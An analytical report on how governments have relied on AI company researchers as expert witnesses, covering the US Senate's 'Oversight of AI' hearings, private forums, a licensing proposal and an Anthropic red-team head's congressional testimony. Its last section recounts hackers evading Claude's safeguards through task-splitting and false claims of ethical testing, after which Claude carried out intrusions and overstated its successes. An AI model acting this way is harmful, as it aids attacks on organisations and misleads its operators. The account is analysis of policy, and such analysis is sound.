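# AI company safety researchers as expert sources for governments and international assessments

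## How company researchers became expert sources on AI risk

Since 2023, governments and international bodies have relied on AI companies' own researchers to learn what advanced AI systems can do and how they might fail. These researchers have testified before legislatures, supplied the results of safety tests, taken jobs in new government bodies, and written or reviewed parts of international assessments. Most of them work or used to work at one of the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose models. People in the field call these companies labs.

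Governments that consult AI company researchers get knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but the researchers' employers will be subject to any resulting rules. Some critics therefore see the practice as a way for the industry to write its own regulation. Whether they are right in a given case depends on who spoke, whose data they relied on, and how much of what they said ended up in the official text.

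### What the labs had that governments lacked

Company researchers became expert sources partly because their employers had the models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and universities working alone produced one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the count is not comprehensive, but it leans towards the state-of-the-art systems that governments worry about. Anyone can use many of these models for a fee, but examining them is harder. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and for several of their largest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data or the length of training.

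The labs also had the test results. Pre-deployment evaluations test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its public release, so they require access to the unreleased model, which the developer controls. Labs publish their own results in documents called system cards. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak (2023) used this dependence on developers to argue for government testing. He said that only the developers were checking whether AI was safe, and that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". This was slightly overstated, since a non-profit called ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release, though only with the companies' permission.

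AI researchers also drifted towards industry, a shift that Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, trace to 2012, when deep learning began to win contests and the computing power needed for research began to climb. Using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, they compared AI conferences with an estimate of how those conferences would have developed without deep learning. Large technology firms published about 44 more papers a year per AI conference than the estimate, and universities ranked between 201st and 300th in the world published 14 fewer. Elite universities gained almost as much as the firms did, so companies did not simply displace academia. But the firms could pay more, and they held data that no university had. Stanford HAI reports that in 2024 nearly 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and fewer than 5% went into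 government.

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the UK government's new taskforce on advanced AI, the department that housed it had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most capable models. That researcher had paused his PhD to take the job, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth wrote in his second report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to join, because AI companies offered more money and prestige.

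### How much of the research came from companies

Counting published papers gives a better idea of how lopsided the expertise was. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They divided credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors were at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

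On that measure, the companies wrote 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, a corporate share of about 30%. But the company papers received about 60% of the citations, with 119,845 to the university papers' 78,858. Among the 1,178 papers that Strauss and colleagues classed as safety and reliability research, the companies wrote about 37% after the same adjustment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities.

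Google DeepMind drew 69,453 citations, much of the corporate total. Without it, the corporate share of citations falls to about 39%, which is still high for four companies that wrote about 13% of the remaining papers.

Citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether its findings are right or who had the idea first. Strauss and colleagues note that academics often establish the concepts that companies then refine. A paper can also collect citations because it introduced a widely used tool. The sample lacks the full citation record of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, so the corporate total is probably too low. It also leaves out all other universities and the non-profits, so the 60% figure is a share of eleven institutions' citations, not of the whole field's. Finally, it excludes system cards, in which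 labs report tests of particular models.

So the study supports a narrower claim than people sometimes make for it. A government in 2023 could have found plenty of academics who understood generative AI, since the six universities published more than twice as many papers as the five companies, but it could not easily have found one who had tested an unreleased model. The company papers also differed in topic, concentrating on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and testing, mostly before release. A keyword search found eight company papers on misinformation and 53 academic ones. Officials who learned about AI risk mainly from the companies' publications would have read little about harms from products already in use.

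### From the first hearings to late 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and other lab leaders and academic scientists testified in the following months. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In his closing speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing models before release (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Participants also commissioned the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. At the same time, Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks.

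In September 2025 California's governor signed a bill requiring large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and which safeguards it will apply if a model reaches them. Labs had already been writing such policies voluntarily since 2023.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were racing to build systems that would outdo the best humans at everything.

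In November, members of the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When AI systems malfunction, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out why (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Other proposals aim to reduce this reliance on AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three bills before Congress. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use independent verification organisations.

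### Who is speaking, and for whom

Lab researchers can serve governments in several ways. Some answer questions in public, usually before legislators who cannot check the answers on the spot. Some supply test results and may never meet the officials, who can read the results in a system card. Some take jobs in government bodies, and some review or help write assessments that other officials will later treat as summaries of the science.

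One body can draw on several of these arrangements at once. The advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce included Paul Christiano, who had earlier run a research team at OpenAI. The Taskforce's staff included people with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work with the security firm Trail of Bits, had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing system Codex. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had also promised the Taskforce deep access to their models. Christiano and Khlaaf had both left OpenAI by then, and the department's conflict-of-interest policy covered all appointments. Even so, how independent the Taskforce was of the labs depends on which of these arrangements is considered.

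How closely an expert is tied to a lab also matters. Here, "lab-affiliated researcher" means only a current lab employee, who has a salary, often shares, and a manager who may read the testimony. A former employee who kept shares still gains if the company prospers. One without shares may still have old loyalties or a grievance, and knows less about the company as time passes. Contracted evaluators and grant recipients depend on the lab for future contracts and grants. Even an unpaid outside tester needs the lab's permission to see an unreleased model.

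Kokotajlo's case suggests that working for an AI company can limit what a witness says. He told the senators that he had left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly "so I could speak more freely" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). One resignation does not prove that current employees hold back, but it is a reason to ask them what they are not allowed to discuss.

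Safety researchers, chief executives and policy staff all speak for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but their jobs differ. Safety researchers look for faults in models, and the good ones publish what they find. Chief executives answer for revenue and strategy, and policy staff negotiate the wording of bills. The chief executives signed the September accord, and their signatures are evidence of what the companies would accept, not of what their safety teams had measured. The roles can overlap, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former research scientist, and chief executives' warnings often rest on their safety teams' work, but a legislator who hears from a chief executive is still not hearing from the researchers directly.

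### Words for influence

Several similar-sounding terms for industry influence imply very different degrees of wrongdoing. The mildest is *conflict of interest*, a financial or professional tie that could bias an expert's judgment, whether or not it does. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research. Disclosing a tie does not remove it, but it lets readers take it into account. The *revolving door* is the movement of staff between companies and the public bodies that oversee them, as when people from DeepMind joined the British taskforce. It can bring in skills that a ministry cannot develop itself.

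Researchers who interviewed AI policy experts in 2024 named two further channels of company influence. *Agenda-setting* means steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss. In his Royal Society speech, for example, Sunak argued that leaders had to act because the biggest developers were themselves warning of the dangers. The term applies even if the developers were sincere and right. *Information management* means choosing what to release to policymakers, what to withhold, and when. The labs' decision to stop publishing the size of their models fits this description, even if they made it mainly to keep secrets from competitors.

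*Framing*, the way a problem is stated, has a deeper influence because it settles which risks count and which remedies look reasonable before anyone has gathered evidence. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, something to adjust before release. An older framing treats bias as a statistical disparity that an auditor can measure in real decisions about loans or jobs. The newer framing leaves the remedy to the lab, while the older one calls for giving outsiders access. The evidence for this shift is a handful of company publications, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a finding.

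The most serious charge is *regulatory capture*. Some scholars, such as the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), apply the term to any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would cover almost every consultation, so it is more useful to define capture narrowly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A hypothetical example is a licence so expensive that only the existing labs could afford it, adopted at their urging and with no gain in safety.

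*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier scholarship that neither influence nor agreement alone amounts to regulatory capture. It also reports that in 2,664 public comments on American AI policy, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, once comment length was held constant. This counts against the assumption that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. However, the result covers businesses of every kind and only written comments, so it would not include a private briefing on a lab's test results.

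### Presence, evidence and adoption

It helps to separate three questions: who was heard (presence), whose data the claims rested on (evidence), and whose framing entered the official text or law (adoption). Commentators tend to stop at the first, since witness lists are public and quick to count.

Hearing from independent experts does not guarantee independent evidence. Suppose a parliamentary committee wants to know whether a new model would help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. It calls ten witnesses. Two work for the lab that built the model, and the other eight come from universities, hospitals and a public health charity, with no ties to any lab. Only one experiment on the question exists. The lab designed it, ran it on its own model, chose the graders, and published a summary in its system card. All ten witnesses cite that summary. They disagree about whether it is alarming,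 and the committee's report describes a lively debate among independent experts. But all their evidence comes from the lab's experiment, so nobody at the hearing could have known if the lab had made a mistake in it.

Conversely, a committee might hear only from lab employees whose results a government institute has already reproduced on the same model. Although this committee would hear no independent witnesses, its evidence would have been independently reproduced, so its conclusions would deserve more trust than the first committee's on the narrow question of what the model can do.

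Adoption needs the most care. If the first committee recommends that every developer run the same experiment before releasing a model, the lab's way of posing the problem becomes public policy. That might be sensible, because a company can be the first to notice a real danger. The recommendation becomes suspect if the committee never asked whether the experiment predicts real harm, or if it dropped another remedy, such as tighter controls on the sale of laboratory supplies, because it had no data on that remedy.

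## The Senate hearings and forums of 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal introduced the first hearing as one of a series "intended to write the rules of AI", so the hearings are a good place to look for company framings that may have entered American law through testimony.

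| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for artificial intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on artificial intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
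| Between the third and sixth hearings | The future of journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| Between the third and sixth hearings | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
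| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University, formerly on OpenAI's board), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face, formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley, formerly Meta) |

According to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), senators and witnesses at the third hearing discussed corporate accountability, the labelling of AI content, children's safety, national security, jobs, competition and intellectual property.

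### How many witnesses came from industry

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and puts industry at ten of sixteen. Her appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses, the total she reports elsewhere in the paper. She labels eight of them as tech industry, three as partly industry (Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell) and two as formerly industry (Toner and Saunders). Industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first group counts and 62% if all three do. She codes Harris as an academic who used to work in civil society, and counting him as industry because he worked at Meta would raise the share to two thirds. The closest match for "ten of sixteen" is the first five hearings, where the eight tech industry witnesses plus Marcus and Bengio make ten of seventeen.

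Even the narrow count includes very different companies. Three of the eight industry witnesses ran small firms in the deepfake business. Only two, Altman and Amodei, worked for a lab when they testified, and both were chief executives. Counting Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, as a lab would raise the number to three. In six hearings, the subcommittee called no safety researcher then employed at a lab, so senators heard about the labs' safety work from company executives or former employees.

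### Altman and the licence

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the May 2023 hearing historic. He said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Altman's main proposal, made in his opening statement, was that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a certain threshold of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Senator Lindsey Graham replied that nobody can build a nuclear reactor without a licence from a federal commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could also take the licence away, and Altman agreed.

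Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of AI companies, had already told Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level body for AI, and he backed Graham's agency. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not back it. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. The only two companies testifying therefore disagreed about the hearing's most important proposal. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that Altman also wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. That would spare small firms, but any that tried to catch up with OpenAI would face a new hurdle.

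Altman argued that OpenAI was careful. He said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its latest model, and that GPT-4 was more truthful and better at refusing harmful requests than any widely used model of similar capability. Only OpenAI could vouch for these claims. Marcus pointed out that outsiders did not even know what data OpenAI had trained the model on. He asked for independent scientists to examine such systems before release, in a process similar to a clinical trial.

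Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. He then asked for Altman's biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus's turn came, he told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world". Marcus had no test results of his own, but he knew the labs' arguments well enough to improve the questioning.

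Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for also meeting privately with senators to help guide what the senators were going to do. Witness lists don't record that sort of contact.

### Amodei beside two professors

In July, Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a bioweapon require specialised knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that current AI tools could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would supply all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. Anthropic had briefed government officials, who he said all found the results disquieting.

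The finding deserves more trust than the forecast. The senators had only Anthropic's word for the finding, but Amodei hedged it, and it described something testers had seen. The forecast assumes that a model that can do some of the steps now will soon be able to do the hardest ones. In his opening statement, Amodei offered little support for this assumption beyond calling it a straightforward extrapolation.

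Blumenthal had read the written testimony beforehand, and in his opening remarks he put the timeline for biological dangers at two years, a year less than the forecast from Amodei's lab, and said it might be shorter. The hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), shows that he attributed this timeline to "a number of" the witnesses, but Amodei was the only one who gave a date for biological attacks in his opening statement.

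Later Blumenthal told the panel that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, though maybe not by much. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. His correction is more credible because he took the risk seriously, having just testified that even a five-year horizon worried him.

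Two of the three witnesses were professors, but the only test of dangerous capabilities in the opening statements was Anthropic's. Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, gave one reason why academics struggle to get such evidence. He had spent three years negotiating a research collaboration with a large platform, and the company backed out at the end. An official at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, told him he was about the tenth person with the same story. The platform's data concerned social media rather than AI models, but the problem is similar.

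The professors' proposals went further than Amodei's. Bengio wanted licences for people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. Russell supported licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. Amodei did not mention licences in his opening statement. He proposed that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. This would have much the same effect as licensing if the tests worked. But he said that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that regulation without a way to measure the risk would become a rubber stamp. He asked Congress to fund measurement research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory.

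Hawley asked Amodei about Anthropic's investors. Amodei first said he did not remember the exact size of Google's stake, then accepted that press reports of a $300 million investment and a share of at least 10% sounded broadly right. He added that Google had no board seats. This was a good use of a public hearing because it gave the other senators and the public a reason to consider Anthropic's backers as well as its research.

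Amodei's testimony also fitted the rest of the hearing. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was meant to note a handful of quotations about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and it remarks that a surprising amount of the hearing dealt with the subject. Amodei, the lab's chief executive, was not solely responsible for that focus, since Bengio and Russell held similar views.

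### The people who had left

Blumenthal and Hawley took a different approach to the sixth hearing, inviting witnesses to draw on their "firsthand experience in the industry" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). None of the four worked for a lab at the time, though Mitchell was still in the industry as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models.

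*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) concentrated on topics that people inside the leading AI companies discussed very differently from people outside them. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter, saying, "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). An academic could not have told the senators this from experience, and a current employee might have hesitated to. But it was one man's recollection of a company he had left, and OpenAI had no witness there to respond.

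The hearing also took up legal protection for whistleblowers, the subject that Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) picked out in its report. Such protection bears directly on the quality of expert evidence. If current employees could safely contradict their employers, legislators would depend less on the memories of former ones. (Lab researchers did testify elsewhere later, but as their employers' representatives.)

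Harris testified that AI companies call for regulation in public while their lobbyists arrive "with the goal of killing or hobbling every piece of legislation related to AI". *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that he also argued that a clear federal law would help the companies, because the alternative was a tangle of 50 different state laws.

Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an audience member's account, reports that witnesses insisted throughout this testimony that government could still change the industry's direction.

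### Leach's three understandings

The former insiders' optimism about regulation conflicts with Leach's reading of the series as a whole. She reviewed about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings, listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, sorted passages into broad themes, and wrote memos on recurring shared ideas about AI. She reports three "understandings" that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up.

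The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change or cancer, but that its current systems could not. Leach argues that senators tended to repeat such hopes without the caveat. But the most extravagant promise in her paper came from an academic, Russell, who estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that he did not explain at the hearing where the number came from.

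The second understanding is that AI is inevitable. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said the pause some experts wanted would not happen because the industry was in a gold rush. Leach calls the third understanding AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and must stay ahead of China's. Gupta warned the senators against the Chinese model of regulation, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

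Leach's quotations leave little doubt that senators and executives shared these ideas, but the transcripts give several reasons to question whether the senators got them from the executives. Booker talked about the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening statement that same morning, before any witness had spoken. He may have picked it up in one of his private meetings with the companies or read it in a newspaper.

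Leach also reads too much into some of the quotations. She introduces the hands-off, nationalist approach with Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an American way of putting things in place, but in the July transcript Klobuchar was asking for guardrails and worrying that the United States would otherwise defer to other countries' rules. Leach quotes Blumenthal's praise for AI's "enormously productive uses," but he added in the same sentence that the participants had not really talked about them much.

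Leach is the paper's only author and reports no second coder to check whether another reader would sort the passages the same way. She doesn't count how often each idea came up. She was also looking for beliefs that rest on older visions of progress or on industry's view of the public interest, which made her likely to find them and miss competing ones. None of the testimony she quotes comes from the hearing on journalism or the one with former insiders, where one might expect the most criticism of the companies. The study also doesn't test whether testimony changed anyone's mind, which would take interviews or a comparison of what senators said before and after meeting the companies.

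Leach's largest omission is licensing. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the power of the companies building it, but never mentions that Altman had proposed licences and Blumenthal had endorsed them. Altman may have been insincere, but a licence that an agency can revoke does limit a company's power. All three of her understandings are reasons to leave the industry alone, but the labs' most distinctive message in the May and July hearings was that their technology was dangerous and the government should step in. That message plainly reached the senators too. Leach's study is more useful as a record of what senators and witnesses both took for granted than as evidence of who persuaded whom.

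### Schumer's closed forums

Senators also consulted the industry in private. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, meetings meant to inform future AI policy. Of the 22 people reported to be attending, 13 were chief executives of technology companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. They included Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The count seems to include Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who came from the industry but had stopped running Microsoft and Google years before.

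The Daily Beast found only three researchers, ethicists or advocates on the list, and one of them, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic. Counting him as industry gives 14 company figures and leaves two researchers or advocates, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Tristan Harris of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. The other guests included union leaders such as Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Meredith Stiehm of the screenwriters' guild. Industry had almost two thirds of the seats, compared with 38% of the witnesses at the six public hearings on the narrow count. The forum figures cover only the first forum, so they can't show how balanced the whole series was.

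Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the first forum mattered more than later ones because it set the tone. Raji suspected that officials left out academics and civil society because they wrongly assumed these groups knew less about the technology. The assumption was partly right, since few outsiders had tested an unreleased model, but company chiefs were an odd choice to fill that gap. As Raji said, many of them would be speaking for their policy and communications teams.

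Senators from both parties objected to the format. Elizabeth Warren complained that they could only submit written questions to the guests, and Hawley called it ridiculous for "monopolists" to tell senators how to shape the rules. Schumer publicly defended the forum for its breadth, saying it brought together top voices from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts. The union leaders' presence partly supports him, but breadth does not address Warren's objection. Hawley had got Amodei to discuss Google's stake by asking him follow-up questions in public, which the forum's rules did not allow.

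### What became of the licence

The licensing proposal got further than most ideas from the hearings. By late July 2023, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development was first on his list of potential rules. He and Hawley then published a framework for legislation. According to The Daily Beast, it called for an oversight body, more openness about how companies develop AI, and licences to develop and deploy AI models. The outlet dates the framework to June, probably confusing it with the senators' separate bill on legal immunity for AI companies, since Blumenthal was still inviting comments on licensing in July.

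Within about four months, a proposal from a lab's chief executive had entered an official text. People outside OpenAI had also shaped or supported it. Graham had suggested that an agency should be able to withdraw the licence, Marcus had supported the agency, and two academics with no lab's interests to protect had endorsed licensing in July. IBM had opposed the agency. Any industry influence therefore came from only one part of the industry, and independent experts agreed with the proposal.

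Agreement among experts doesn't make licensing a good idea, and nobody in either hearing offered evidence that it would work for AI. Speakers instead compared AI with nuclear reactors, cars and aeroplanes. Venkatasubramanian thought such comparisons failed. He said the Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug because the drug has a clearly specified purpose, while people can use an AI model for many things its maker never intended. The Daily Beast also reports a worry that only the big companies could afford a licence.

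Blumenthal himself told the July panel that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate. He wanted to let people harmed by AI sue the companies directly, as a check on the regulator. Russell had suggested another remedy, compulsory recall. A company whose system broke a rule would have to withdraw it until the company could show that the system would never break the rule again. In his view, the threat of going out of business would push money towards safety. The Daily Beast's summary of the framework mentions licences but not recalls.

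The licensing proposal got as far as a framework from two senators but did not become law. When the former insiders testified in September 2024, the United States had no federal AI safeguards, and two years later the labs' accord with the White House was still voluntary.

The explanation I find most persuasive for this framework's failure is that Congress rarely passes laws about technology. Hawley complained in July that senators talked a lot about Big Tech and never brought serious legislation to the floor, and Durbin had said in May that the Senate's founders designed it to slow things down. With so few bills passing for any reason, the framework's failure is weak evidence of who influenced it. The most prominent lab had asked for licensing and not got it, which could mean that the labs had little power over Congress. Harris's testimony suggests instead that the companies asked for rules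 in public and worked against them in private, but he did not claim that OpenAI had lobbied against this framework, and the hearings produced no proof that it did.

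## Anthropic's red-team head before Congress and the New York City Council

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on 17 December 2025. No safety researcher working for a lab at the time testified at any of the Senate subcommittee's six hearings. Graham's team tests AI models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for the ability to act without supervision. He had earlier advised the British prime minister on science and technology. On 5 October 2026 he testified again, before the New York City Council.

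The House committee had read an Anthropic report about Chinese hackers, and much of its hearing was about China. The New York City Council met after a month of public warnings about AI, including one from a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. The council heard from both him and Graham.

### An invitation built on one company's report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign in which hackers had used its model Claude to do most of the work. The company believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Less than two weeks later, three Republican chairmen invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

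Eleven of the twelve footnotes in their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article published the same day as the report. The chairmen cited no government agency, victim or outside security firm. They passed on some of Anthropic's caveats, including that Claude had exaggerated its progress and made up credentials. But they also wrote, in their own voice, that the incident "demonstrates" what a state-backed hacker can now do with commercial American AI. The committee had accepted the company's account before anyone testified, and it planned to discuss the implications.

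Anthropic sent Graham instead of Amodei. He was a sensible choice for questions about what Claude could do, but according to the letter, the company's Threat Intelligence team had uncovered the campaign. He was presenting colleagues' work when he discussed the details of the investigation.

The other three witnesses also came from companies, and their advice tended to match their companies' business. Eddy Zervigon's firm, Quantum XChange, sells encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and he asked Congress to pay for federal agencies to adopt it. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter whose venture firm invests only in cybersecurity, recommended autonomous defence systems. Royal Hansen of Google, which sells cloud computing, wanted organisations to replace their old technology. The advice may be good, but all four witnesses had a commercial interest in the subject.

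Two Democrats drew attention to groups that were not represented on the panel. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped that members would soon hear from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Delia Ramirez wrote that members should not ignore the privacy and civil rights experts who objected to the Department of Homeland Security's own use of AI for surveillance.

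### What Graham claimed

The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains Graham's oral statement and a longer written one. In them he described an attack in which a human operator gave Claude a target and Claude surveyed several targets at once. Claude then searched their systems for weaknesses, using many of the same open-source tools that defenders use. Finally, it tried to break in, copy sensitive information and sort it by its value to spies.

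The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. They avoided Anthropic's safeguards by spreading the work over many accounts, so that each piece looked harmless, and by telling Claude they were running ethical security tests.

Graham said that Claude had automated 80% to 90% of the work, and members repeated the figure. In his written statement, he explained it as a share of the campaign's tasks, which is different from a share of the hackers' time. Claude often reported successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its results. Hackers who hand over 90% of their tasks but must check each result may save far less than 90% of their time. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. That estimate is more useful to legislators, but he did not explain how Anthropic arrived at it.

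Graham explained why Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. The hackers had used a sophisticated network to hide their location, and their targets resembled those of earlier Chinese operations. They also kept Chinese working hours, with lunch breaks, and took Chinese public holidays off. Together these clues make a reasonable case, although they came from Anthropic's records and working hours are easy to fake.

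Graham said the company had shared technical details with the authorities and with partners, including other labs. Some of them may have confirmed the account, but none told the committee that they had. No member asked Hansen, who was sitting at the same table, whether Google had seen the same hackers.

Coates came closest to giving an outside security expert's opinion of the report. He thought the automation was an important development, though the hacking methods might not have been new. Graham agreed that the methods were not new. But Coates was relying on Anthropic's report too, so his opinion was a second interpretation of the same evidence.

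The wider claim that AI was making hackers more capable had better support, so the committee had reason to believe it even if Anthropic had got parts of its own case wrong. Coates cited research from Stanford in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human participants at finding weaknesses in a live network. Hansen said Google's analysts had found malicious software that, while running, uses a language model to write new code or disguise itself. He told the committee that hackers were "deploying" such software, but wrote in his statement that they were "experimenting with" it.

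### What members questioned, and what they let pass

The best questions came from members who admitted they were not experts. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham described the hackers' disguises, and Magaziner replied that a request to find security weaknesses should immediately raise a flag. Graham had just agreed that this was one of the key issues in cybersecurity. Defenders make the same request for good reasons, so a model that refused it would also hinder them.

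Magaziner then asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate safeguards. Only Hansen answered, describing Google's own security framework and an industry coalition. Magaziner's time was up, and the panel never told him whether companies should have a legal duty to prevent this sort of misuse.

Graham could not answer two other questions that a CISA official probably could have. His main request was that labs and government share more information about threats, but when Dale Strong of Alabama asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with that. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, asked which part of the department deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, and Graham offered to follow up.

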